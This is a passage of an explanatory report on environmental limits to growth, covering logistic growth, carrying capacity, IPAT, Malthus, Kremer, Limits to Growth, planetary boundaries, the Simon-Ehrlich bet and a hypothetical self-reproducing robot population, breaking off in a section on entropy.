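# Robot populations, human numbers and the limits of the environment

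## What do growth, limits and a robot species mean here?

Environmental limits to growth are the constraints that finite materials, energy and capacity to absorb waste place on a population and its economy. Debate about these limits has mostly concerned people, from the English clergyman Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that human numbers tend to grow faster than the food supply, to present-day disputes over climate. A newer branch of the debate concerns machines. If robots, factories and computers could one day build more of themselves without human workers, their numbers could grow too, perhaps much faster than human numbers ever did. They would need ore, electricity and somewhere to release their heat.

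People who argue about this often treat three separate dangers as one. An economy can run out of a material. It can overload its surroundings with waste and heat while materials remain plentiful. Or it can avoid both and still leave humans badly off, because machines have taken control of the land, energy and minerals that humans need. Evidence that one danger is easing may not be evidence that another is. For example, a falling copper price is no reason to worry less about the climate.

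### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so the amount added keeps rising along with the total. The most convenient measure of such growth is the doubling time, which is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the yearly growth rate. In *How many people can the Earth support?*, the population scientist Joel Cohen (2017) calculated that humanity would double in 59 years at its growth rate of nearly 1.2 per cent a year, though he thought it very unlikely that the rate would hold.

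If a population of 1,000 robots doubles every year, it reaches 1,024,000 after ten years, because ten doublings multiply any quantity by 1,024. After twenty years it exceeds a billion. At the human growth rate, ten doublings would take almost six centuries.

The same arithmetic applies to any claim that resources are vast. If someone discovered a thousand times more of whatever the population needs, the population could double about ten more times. That would take centuries for people growing at 1.2 per cent a year, but a decade for the robots.

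### The logistic curve and carrying capacity

Nothing physical keeps doubling forever. In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published an equation for growth that slows as it approaches a ceiling, now called logistic growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the population size, dN/dt is how fast it changes, and r is the growth rate it would have without crowding. K is the carrying capacity. *Density-dependent growth*, a chapter of an online ecology text, describes it as the size at which crowding prevents further increase. When N is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When N is half of K, the bracket is one half, so the percentage growth rate is half of r. The bracket is zero at K, where growth stops, and negative above K, where the population shrinks.

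If the 1,000 robots have a carrying capacity of one million, there are about 31,000 of them after five years, compared with 32,000 without a limit, a difference that a careless census would miss. After ten years there are about 506,000 instead of 1,024,000, and after twenty about 999,000 instead of more than a billion. The early part of a growth curve therefore gives very little evidence of where the limit lies, or whether there is one, so optimists and pessimists can both find support for their views in the same five years of data.

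The equation is a simplification, and ecology teachers present it as one. The University of Idaho course notes *Fish & Wildlife Population Ecology* list its assumptions, including that crowding slows growth without delay and that K never changes. Real populations break both assumptions. If the slowdown is delayed, a population can grow past K, and it may ruin its soil or pasture before growth slows.

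The idea of a constant K has its origin in shipping. Verhulst never used the term "carrying capacity". In *The Genesis, History, and Limits of Carrying Capacity*, Nathan Sayre of the University of California, Berkeley, found the earliest use in an 1845 American report on shipping duties. Boilers and other machinery filled much of a steamship's hold, so the old measure of tonnage overstated the cargo it could take, and officials wanted a figure for what the ship could carry. A fixed figure makes sense for a ship, because its builder designed it to carry a certain load. Later writers applied the phrase to pastures, then to wildlife, then to humanity, and it still suggested a fixed number that could be calculated.

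One of Sayre's examples is the rabbits that settlers brought to New Zealand. They multiplied with almost nothing to check them, and an 1886 article described their effect on the country's capacity to carry livestock as ruinous. A fast-breeding new species had lowered the number of sheep the land could support, even though the land's area and rainfall had not changed.

Human technology and habits can also raise or lower the limit. Cohen noted that the world's farms grew about 2.5 billion tonnes of cereals a year, enough food energy for 10 to 12 billion people. But in 2015–16 people ate only 43 per cent of it. Another 36 per cent fed animals, and the rest went mostly to industry. The number of people the same fields can support therefore depends heavily on how much meat people eat. Fertiliser, irrigation and better seed increase the harvest, and so increase K. This is a large part of why published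 estimates of how many people the Earth can support have never converged. Cohen counted at least ninety since 1679, ranging from under a billion to more than a billion billion billion, and they have become more scattered over time. He calls human carrying capacity a specious metaphor because people, unlike a herd, can choose what to consume and produce.

An alternative is to keep the equation but let K change. In *Carrying capacity*, Meyer and Ausubel (1999) built a model in which the limit rises along an S-shaped curve as people invent and adopt new technologies. When they tested it on the historical populations of England and Japan, two pulses of growth with one change of limit between them appeared to fit. This is a sensible change, but a model with an adjustable limit can fit many histories after the fact. It doesn't predict when the next invention will come or guarantee that there will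 be one.

### Stocks, flows and sinks

K also combines three kinds of limit: stocks, flows and sinks. Oil and ores are stocks. The Earth holds a certain amount, and extraction reduces what is left in the ground. Burned oil is gone, but the metal from ores survives in products and scrap. Sunlight and rainfall are flows, which arrive at a fixed rate regardless of use. They never run out, but they limit how much a population can use each year. The atmosphere and oceans are sinks for waste, and space is a sink for the heat that the Earth radiates.

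Growth affects stocks, flows and sinks differently. A stock that would last 1,000 years at today's rate of use lasts only about 115 years if use grows by 3 per cent a year. A flow causes no trouble until demand reaches it, after which the economy cannot grow unless someone finds a more efficient way to use the flow. Sinks can cause trouble long before anything looks scarce.

The ecological economist Herman Daly turned these distinctions into rules in *Toward Some Operational Principles of Sustainable Development* (1990). He held that people should harvest renewable resources no faster than they regenerate, emit waste no faster than ecosystems can absorb it, and use up non-renewable resources no faster than they create renewable substitutes. He used coal to illustrate the difference between a stock and a sink. Coal is plentiful in the ground, but the capacity to absorb the emissions from burning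 it runs out sooner.

Carbon dioxide has since become the standard case, and it shows that a sink can change size. Oceans and land ecosystems remove about half of all human-caused carbon emissions, according to *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025), a summary by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. But warming weakens these sinks. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (2025) cites research that found them about 15 per cent weaker over the past decade than they would have been without climate change. The other half of the emissions builds up in the air, and once governments choose a maximum temperature, the room left for emissions behaves like a stock. The news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) that the world can emit at most another 150 billion tonnes if warming is to stay at 1.5 degrees in the long run. That is less than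 four years of emissions at the 2026 level of about 43.3 billion tonnes.

Space is an unlimited sink for heat, but a planet can only radiate more heat by becoming hotter.

Daly also made an argument about saws that applies almost unchanged to robots. Workers and tools can replace one another because both transform material, but neither can replace the material itself. Twice as many saws will not build a house from half the lumber, apart from small savings such as a thinner blade that makes less sawdust. If he is right, robots could take over every human job in an economy and its need for raw materials would hardly shrink. Many economists think he underrated how far ingenuity can make a resource go further or find a substitute for it. But his narrower point, that more machines do not create more ore, seems hard to dispute.

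### The IPAT identity

To get from a population to its environmental impact, researchers often use a piece of bookkeeping called IPAT:

impact = population × affluence × technology

Affluence here means output per person. Technology (T) means impact per unit of output, so a cleaner economy has a *lower* T. Some versions, including the one in LibreTexts' *The IPAT Equation*, use consumption instead of output.

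dpa-AFX put carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels at 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026. About 8.3 billion people each produce on average about $15,000 worth of goods and services a year, so world output is roughly $125 trillion. Dividing emissions by output gives a T of about 0.31 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar. If the population grew by a tenth and output per person doubled, world output would be 2.2 times as large. T would then have to fall by 55 per cent to keep emissions where they are, or by 77 per cent to cut them in half.

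When T is calculated by dividing impact by output, the three factors always multiply back to the impact. The identity is true by definition, so it cannot show what caused what. T is a remainder, and it can fall without any new technology. It falls when an engineer designs a better power station, but also when people spend more on haircuts and less on steel.

The formula came out of a dispute over how to divide the blame for environmental damage among its factors. Around 1970 the biologist Barry Commoner was telling audiences that faulty technology accounted for 95 per cent of environmental problems, and he supported the claim with a version of the identity. Paul Ehrlich, also a biologist, and John Holdren, then finishing a doctorate in physics and engineering, rewrote it as I = P × A × T to attack his claim. They argued that because the factors multiply, a dirty technology does far more harm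 in a large, rich society than in a small, poor one, so blame cannot be assigned to each factor separately. They added that the factors are not independent, since a change in one tends to cause changes in the others. Holdren (2018), in *A Brief History of "IPAT"*, recounts the dispute as a participant and takes some pleasure in Commoner's errors, but the point about multiplication does not depend on his account. Chertow (2000), in *The IPAT Equation and Its Variants*, used the formula's successive forms to trace how, over the next thirty years, many environmentalists came to accept technology as part of the remedy.

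The P in IPAT counts only people, so an economy of robots that mostly built more robots would appear in the formula as an enormous rise in affluence, even if no person became richer. It is clearer to calculate the impact of machines by multiplying their number by the power each one uses and by the impact of each unit of power.

### What a robot species is

In this report, a robot species is a population of machines that can make more of its kind without human labour. No single robot has to copy itself. A welding arm cannot make another welding arm, but automated mines, smelters, chip plants, power stations and assembly robots might together make every part of one. The robots need not be conscious or hostile to humans. No such population exists today, since people still work at many points in the chain from ore to finished robot.

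The idea is older than the word "robot". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of self-reproducing machines in nineteenth-century thought, quotes Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator is awed by machines making machines in Manchester. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, read Charles Darwin soon after settling there and applied the theory of evolution to machines. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in the Christchurch newspaper The Press on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. Butler wrote that humans are creating their own successors and will one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind masters because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. But he also allowed that machines might in time develop reproductive organs of their own, which would remove the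 reason for the kindness. The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. People still disagree about how seriously he meant it.

Butler took the most useful step nine years later, in *Erewhon* (1872), when he answered the objection that no steam engine ever gave birth to a steam engine. He argued that a complicated machine is "a city or society", in which special machines breed each part and others put the parts together. He pointed out that red clover cannot reproduce without bees, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system. On that view, human workers play the role of the bees, and the machines of 1872 were already reproducing in a sense. The definition of a robot species keeps Butler's idea that machines can reproduce as a society, but it is stricter because it is met only once human labour is no longer necessary.

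Around 1867 the young Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, imagined machines that made slightly varied copies of themselves, so that natural selection would favour those best at finding fuel. In 1879 George Eliot wrote a character who foresaw machines that would supply, repair and reproduce themselves, and would put first unskilled and then skilled people out of work. In the twentieth century the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines.

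By the 1980s the idea had reached people who built robots for a living. Hans Moravec, who directed a mobile robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) that machines would sooner or later handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". He called this a genetic takeover, in which culture would pass from one generation of machines to the next and would no longer need human bodies. According to Kirkus Reviews, he believed that robots of human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by about 2038. In the preface to his next book, Moravec (1998) judged that his near-term forecasts had held up well with one big exception, which was that there were still no general-purpose robots to help around the house. That exception matters because a robot species would need physical skill as much as intelligence.

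Butler's letter is about who would rule. It leaves aside how much iron and coal a breeding population of engines would use, and where the smoke would go. Considering his engines in terms of doubling times and sinks raises three questions. Do environmental limits bind a growing population, or do they keep receding? Does technology loosen them, and does it loosen the limits on waste as readily as the limits on materials? And what changes when the growing population is made of machines, which need no farmland or clean air and might double in a year or less? Two centuries of human growth offer plenty of evidence about limits and technology, but there is no record yet of machines that multiply on their own, so that part of the report has to rely on engineering estimates and physics.

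## Has human population growth run into environmental limits?

In 1798 Malthus argued that population can grow faster than the food supply. He wrote that people with plenty to eat could double their numbers every 25 years, as he believed the settlers of the United States had done, while farmers could at best add a fixed amount to the harvest in each 25-year period. At these rates, if Britain started with seven million people and just enough food for them, after a century it would have 112 million people and food for 35 million.

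Malthus's point was that the other 77 million would never live, because something has to hold numbers down before then. People may marry late and have fewer children, which he called the preventive check, or hunger, disease and war may raise the death rate, which he called the positive check. His gloomiest conclusion was that progress doesn't raise wages permanently. If farmers find a better plough or clear a new valley, wages rise and more children survive, but the extra people use up the gain until wages are back where they began. In the logistic equation, invention raises K and N follows, so a more inventive society ends up with more people who are as poor as before.

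### Wages and numbers before industry

Much of the preindustrial record is consistent with population growth running into environmental limits. The Black Death of 1348–49 killed between a third and a half of the people in England but left the farmland intact. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that a labourer's real wage roughly doubled by the middle of the fifteenth century, then lost most of that gain by about 1600 as the population recovered. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor, 2011) looked for the same pattern across countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and found that places with better land or an earlier start in farming had denser populations but barely higher income per person.

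ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) accepts that such interactions happened but doubts that they add up to a trap. Trade routes and unfamiliar germs probably had more to do with the great plagues than hunger did, so the Black Death is good evidence that fewer people meant higher wages, but not that crowding caused the deaths. Preindustrial populations also grew so slowly that they could take centuries to reach the larger size that a new technique could support, and by then another technique or an invasion had often arrived. Two societies with the same grain ration could also have very different living standards if only one had tiled roofs, good pottery and an aqueduct.

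These points weaken Malthus's claim about how people lived more than they weaken his claim about wages. A mechanism that takes several centuries to work can still be real, but it explains little about what a peasant experienced in his lifetime.

### What broke the trap

The trap holds only if population can grow faster than output. During the nineteenth century, new land, railways, machines and organised research raised output in the industrialising countries faster than population grew. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had a factory producing it. Until then, farmers had depended on manure, legumes and imported deposits for the nitrogen that crops need. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues (2008) estimated in *How a Century of Ammonia Synthesis Changed the World* that nitrogen fertiliser was feeding 48 per cent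 of humanity. World cereal yields per hectare have roughly tripled since 1961.

Fertiliser alone would only have raised the carrying capacity, K. The demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones, changed population growth more fundamentally. Death rates fall first, so population surges for some decades until birth rates fall too. Malthus wrote when the surge was just beginning in his country and, as the historian at ACOUP points out, he mistook it for a permanent condition. The world average has since fallen from 5 births per woman in 1950 to 2.24, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), and a population needs about 2.1 to hold steady in the long run. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) notes that two-thirds of people now live in countries below that replacement level. Over the past two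 centuries, prosperity has mostly gone with fewer surviving children, rather than more as Malthus expected.

### Boserup and Kremer

Some economists have argued that population growth helps to create the technology needed to feed more people. Ester Boserup, a Danish economist, made this argument about farming in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965). Where land is abundant, families burn a patch of forest, plant it for a year or two, and leave it to recover for twenty. This takes little work for each sack of grain. As the population grows, they must return to the patch sooner, so they start to weed, manure and plough, and eventually to irrigate and take two harvests a year. Each step yields more food per hectare but often less per hour of work. Farmers may therefore know of a method for generations and have good reason not to use it until crowding makes the extra work worthwhile.

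If Boserup is right, carrying capacity (K) depends partly on population size (N). But population pressure only gives people a reason to change how they produce food; it doesn't guarantee that the new method will be safe. Crowding led Irish smallholders to turn to the potato, which fed more people per acre than grain. When blight ruined the crop from 1845, about a million people died.

Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990*, turned the optimistic idea into a model. Output depends on technology A and population p, with the amount of land fixed:

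Y = A × p^α

Here α is less than 1, so each additional worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Kremer then made a Malthusian assumption, that population grows until output per person returns to subsistence. He added that everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea and that anyone can copy it, so that technology improves faster when there are more people:

growth rate of A = g × p

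The constant g measures how inventive each person is. If output per person stays at subsistence, p can rise only as fast as A allows, which gives the core result:

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

In Michael Kremer's model, the percentage growth rate rises with population instead of staying constant as in ordinary exponential growth, so a population twice as large grows at twice the rate. World population growth did rise roughly in step with population, from under a tenth of a per cent a year in antiquity to about 2 per cent in the 1960s. Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from one another. If the model was right, the larger regions, with more potential inventors, should have advanced further by 1500. The Old World then had nearly 5 people per square kilometre,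 the Americas about 0.4 and Australia under 0.03, while the people of Flinders Island had died out.

The ordering is striking, but five regions are a small sample, and the Old World also had better animals and plants to domesticate. Figures for ancient populations are largely guesswork. The clearest problem with the equation is that a population growing this way becomes infinite on a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated the date as Friday 13 November 2026. On that day there were about 8.3 billion people, and the growth rate had fallen below 1 per cent.

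One version of Kremer's model allows for births falling at high incomes. In the model, more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The demographic transition broke the last of these steps, because higher output no longer led to more people. This might not happen with a robot species, since whoever controlled it could use extra output to build more robots.

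### The famines that Ehrlich expected

Ehrlich, who helped rewrite IPAT, is better known for *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which he declared the battle to feed humanity lost and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve during the 1970s whatever anyone did. Historians estimate that famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people that decade. Since 1968 the population has more than doubled while food per person has risen.

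India, about which Ehrlich was especially pessimistic, harvested about 12 million tonnes of wheat in 1965 and about 20 million in 1970. Before Ehrlich's book came out, Indian farmers had already begun planting short, high-yielding varieties that the agronomist Norman Borlaug had bred in Mexico. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Borlaug cautioned that the gains were a breathing space that continued population growth could use up.

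Ehrlich was also wrong about births. The historian at ACOUP argues that many people who warned of overpopulation in that period assumed that only white populations went through the demographic transition, but it has often gone faster in countries that became prosperous late. Ehrlich also predicted mass starvation despite any emergency effort. That forecast failed, though he could fairly reply that famine might have been far worse without the new wheat.

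### Overshoot in World3

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) had a more careful argument. The Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and industrialists, commissioned it from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included Donella and Dennis Meadows. The team's computer model, World3, links population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources.

In the model's standard run, factories make goods, including new factories, so industry grows exponentially while using up a fixed stock of resources. As the best deposits run out, industry has to put more of its capital into obtaining what is left and has less to invest in growth. Eventually, new investment no longer replaces what wears out. Industry then shrinks, and farms and hospitals lose the fertiliser, fuel and equipment it supplied. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people are young, until the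 death rate catches up, and delays like this one cause growth to overshoot the limit.

The team then doubled the assumed resources. Industry grew larger, but pollution brought it down instead. Very plentiful resources, cleaner industry, better harvests and voluntary birth control together only delayed the decline, which still came before 2100. The runs that stabilised combined technology with deliberate limits on both births and industrial capital. The book concluded that if trends continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072, but the team did not present the curves as forecasts for specific dates.

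Economists objected at once. Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker told the US Congress in 1973 that the model let population, capital and pollution grow exponentially while technology could improve only in occasional steps. Researchers at the University of Sussex found that small, steady yearly improvements in finding resources and controlling pollution could postpone the collapse indefinitely. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed rate of technological improvement, which nobody could measure in 1972.

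Fifty years of data have not settled the question. Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) compared four scenarios with actual figures for population, industrial output, food and other variables. The two closest matches were the scenario with doubled resources, which ends in a collapse from pollution, and the one with very rapid technological progress, which ends in a much softer decline. The scenario in which the world stabilises matched worst. *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2024), by Arjuna Nebel and colleagues, adjusted the model's parameters to fit the historical data more closely. The recalibrated model still showed overshoot and collapse, with most peaks somewhat higher and a few years later, and the downturn beginning within about a decade.

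Herrington's scenarios hardly diverged before 2020, so her data could do little to show which one the world will follow. The robot census has the same problem. Recalibration helps with the rising part of the curve, but the fall still comes from the model's structure, above all its assumption of a finite stock of resources. Anyone who doubts that assumption has little reason to believe the predicted date of the fall.

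### A peak without a famine

*World Population Prospects 2024* (UN, 2024) projects that the world's population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, 700 million fewer than the UN had expected for that year a decade earlier. The projection was still current in July 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. The population keeps growing even with small families because large generations born earlier are now reaching childbearing age.

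The peak may come much sooner. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think world fertility has probably dropped below replacement this year for the first time. They studied 236 countries and found fertility trending downward in 219, with none levelling off. They project that population will peak at about 9 billion in 2056, according to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026). The UN's recent errors have been overestimates, which supports the earlier peak, but a forecast that far ahead depends on how many children people not yet born will want.

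Their paper also complicates the usual story that wealth reduces births. They found that the surprising part of the decline has come in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. They conjecture that modern life in general makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

Hunger does not seem to have caused the slowdown. In Verhulst's equation, growth slows because crowding leaves each individual with less, but human population growth has slowed while the average person has had more to eat. The population curve may end up looking logistic even though people never came near the limit of their food supply.

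That doesn't mean food is secure. Rhein-Zeitung also reports that experts think the Earth could feed 10.3 billion people under optimal conditions but not under present ones. As Cohen's figures showed, much depends on what share of the harvest people eat directly.

### The planetary boundaries

The stronger evidence of limits comes from sinks and ecosystems. In 2009 a group led by the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström proposed nine planetary boundaries for the processes that keep the Earth close to its stable state of the past 11,700 years. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), the newest assessment, appeared in September and lists seven of the nine as crossed. All seven are getting worse, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026). Climate change, damage to the living world, nitrogen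 and phosphorus pollution, and new synthetic substances are in the high-risk zone, while land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. Airborne particles and the ozone layer remain within their global boundaries.

Researchers track each process with one or two measurements. For each measurement, they set a boundary and, in most cases, a second threshold where they judge the risk to be high. The values below come from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025*.

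| Measurement | Boundary | High-risk line | 2025 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 350 | 450 | 423 |
| Forcing from human activity (watts per square metre) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.97 |
| Extinctions per million species per year | 10 | 100 | 100–1,000 |
| Share of natural plant growth taken by people | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Original forest cover remaining | 75% | 54% | 59% |
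| Land with disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% |
| Land with disturbed soil moisture | 12.4% | 50% | 22% |
| Mined phosphorus spread on fields (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 |
| Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 |
| Ocean aragonite saturation (lower is more acidic) | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 |
| Difference in airborne particles between hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
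| Ozone layer (Dobson units) | 277 | 263 | 285.7 |
| Synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing | 0% | none set | above zero |

Miljö & Utveckling's *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord* (2026) reports that carbon dioxide had reached 426 parts per million by 2026. The nitrogen row bears most directly on Malthus, because the constraint has moved from food production to the environment's capacity to absorb waste. Farmers escaped his limit on food by using synthetic fertiliser, and they now fix more than twice as much nitrogen as the boundary allows. The nitrogen that crops don't absorb pollutes air and rivers and leaves stretches of sea without oxygen.

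Some of the fiercest critics of the framework are ecologists who worry about extinction. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, argued that no theory or data support the idea of a global extinction rate beyond which ecosystems collapse. They pointed out that Polynesian settlers in Hawaii wiped out so many species that the world rate must have jumped, yet no planetary disaster followed. They also feared the framework's effect on policy. People who believe in a safe zone may feel free to use it up, and they may stop trusting scientists if a declared catastrophe has no visible consequences.

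The framework's defenders replied in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the planetary boundaries framework* (2017) that the critics had confused a boundary with a tipping point. In their sense, a boundary marks rising risk, and crossing it need not cause immediate, dramatic change. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm answered in *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary* that this left the idea too vague to test. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman (2026) continue the dispute in *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes*, calling the biodiversity boundaries misleading and harmful to conservation in practice.

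In an earlier review, which Scientific American's *Walking the Line* describes, Linus Blomqvist and colleagues objected more broadly that land use, biodiversity, nitrogen, fresh water, particles and chemical pollution have no known global threshold. They argued that it therefore makes more sense to manage, say, a particular river basin than a global total of water.

The critics seem right that setting the boundaries involves judgement. The Potsdam researchers first counted the ocean acidification boundary as crossed in 2025, when the reading of 2.84 was below the minimum they had earlier raised to 2.86. But the objection is much weaker for carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere and warms the planet wherever it is emitted. The number of boundaries crossed, seven out of nine, is a poor measure of how close disaster is. The individual readings, especially those for carbon and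 nitrogen, are better evidence that the economy produces more waste than the environment can absorb without changing.

### Numbers or consumption?

Growth in consumption per person now adds more to carbon emissions than population growth does. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found in its 2022 assessment that during the 2010s rising output per person added about 2.3 per cent a year to emissions and population growth about 1.2 per cent, though gains in energy efficiency offset part of the rise. Consumption is also very uneven. Frank Swiaczny, a German population researcher, told Rhein-Zeitung that the richest tenth of people account for about half of the world's resource use and the poorer half for less than a tenth.

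If the UN is right about population and output per person grows by 2 per cent a year, by 2084 there will be about a quarter more people, each producing on average more than three times as much as people do now. The 1.3 billion people who separate the UN's peak from the lower peak would add about as much to total output as seven years of growth in output per person. Judging by IPAT, even a very early population peak would do little for the climate unless the impact per dollar also fell quickly.

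Demand for cropland and fertiliser depends partly on diet, but it follows population more closely than demand for jet fuel does, because a rich person can take many more flights than a poor one but cannot eat thirty times as much. The population of the Democratic Republic of Congo will probably double between 2024 and 2054. At present incomes, that would barely change the world's carbon emissions, but the country would need about twice as much food. If its farmers cannot raise yields, they will have to clear forest to grow it.

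## Are natural resources limited or boundless?

The Earth contains a fixed amount of copper. Miners have dug up about 800 million tonnes of it, moving from richer ores to poorer ones, yet an hour's wages buy far more copper than they did in 1800. The American economist Julian Simon built a theory of resources around this fact in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), whose title refers to human ingenuity. His theory held for metals during his lifetime, and the geology suggests that it will hold for most of them for some time. His further claim that resources have no limit in any sense that matters is much harder to defend.

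### How a shortage can cure itself

When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and Simon thought the higher price leads people to end the shortage. Prospectors look in places that weren't worth searching before. Manufacturers use less, scrap dealers recover more, and engineers work on substitutes, such as the glass fibres that replaced copper in long telephone cables. People keep the new methods after the shortage has passed, so Simon believed they usually end up better off than if it had never happened.

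In *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, the first chapter of the book's 1996 edition, he measured scarcity by price, preferably compared with wages. Buyers care how long they must work to pay for a tonne of copper, not how much copper is in the ground. A related measure is the share of farming, mining and energy in the value of US output, which fell from nearly half in 1890 to 3.7 per cent in 1988.

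Simon compared forecasting to judging a racehorse, where past results are a better guide than a vet's inspection of the bones. An engineer who divides the known copper by yearly use is like the vet. In 1976 the scientist Earl Cook forecast a steep rise in the price of mercury, partly because the Earth's surface holds a limited amount of it, but the price soon started falling again.

Simon accepted that a trend is a guide only while conditions stay the same, but argued that technology was, if anything, speeding up. He added that if experts foresaw a shortage, speculators would buy the metal now and push up today's price. This second argument is good for the next decade or two but poor for the next century. At 5 per cent interest, copper that will sell for $10,000 a tonne in a hundred years is worth about $76 to a speculator today, so even a certain shortage that far off would barely affect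 the market. Low prices are therefore evidence that no shortage is coming soon, but almost no evidence about whether a limit exists.

### The bet with Ehrlich

In 1980 Simon offered to bet on his theory that the price of any raw material, adjusted for inflation, would fall by any date more than a year away, with his opponents choosing both the material and the date. Paul Ehrlich accepted, together with John Harte and John Holdren, and they chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay him. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat this as a short sale, in which Simon sold metals he didn't own. The terms were riskier for him, since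 a price can fall by at most 100 per cent but can rise by any amount.

World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade. The basket's price rose only from $1,000 to $1,003.93, according to Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021), while prices in general rose by 57.4 per cent. To keep up with inflation, the metals would have had to cost about $1,574. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, roughly the difference. Because the cheque was in 1990 dollars, it represented a real fall in the metals' price of about 36 per cent, not the 58 per cent that a comparison with the original $1,000 suggests.

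Simon was also lucky with his dates. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, replayed the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008, using US Geological Survey prices. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8 per cent. He would also have won 59.5 per cent of the 25-year periods. The decade from 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst for him. According to Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), Simon would have won eight of the ten bets that began in the 1980s, four of those from the 1990s and none of those from the 2000s, though most of the last group had not yet run for ten years. In 1996 Simon made another bet, on the price of timber, and paid up a year later because he expected to lose.

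The ninety-nine periods provide limited evidence because neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years, and a century contains only ten separate decades. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) took the decades one at a time, metal by metal, and found that each man would have won about half. Over more than a century, real prices fluctuated with little trend, while yearly copper output grew 40-fold and nickel output 250-fold. This long record supports Simon better than his own bet did, because a ten-year price change mostly reflects booms, wars and cartels, whereas a flat price through a 40-fold rise in output means that miners have kept pace with demand. Since wages rose over the same period, the metals also became easier to afford.

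Ehrlich wasn't persuaded. According to a column on the bet by Donella Meadows, of the *Limits to Growth* team, he compared Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is going well so far. The resource that worried Ehrlich most was the planet's capacity to absorb human impacts. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including temperature, carbon dioxide in the air, tropical forest and fish catches. Simon refused, saying that he had predicted how well the athletes would perform, while they wanted to bet on the condition of the track. *Care to Wager Again*, by Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead in the first decade on the indicators that can be measured properly.

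The two bets covered different things. Metals are stocks with owners, who charge more when supplies tighten. Nobody owns the atmosphere, which is a sink for waste, so for most of history people polluted it for free and no rising price led them to look for alternatives. *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* (Lawn, 2010) adds that even a metal's price shows only relative scarcity. If every resource became harder to get at the same pace, the price of copper in terms of tin would stay the same.

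### Entropy and substitution

In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born economist who had taught Herman Daly, used physics to attack the idea of endless growth. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy and matter have spread out into forms nobody can use. A power station can burn a lump of coal only once. The energy still exists afterwards, as slight warmth in air and water, but it can't drive the turbine again. Georgescu-Roegen saw the whole economy as a similar process that takes in concentrated fuel and ore and gives out heat, smoke and rust.

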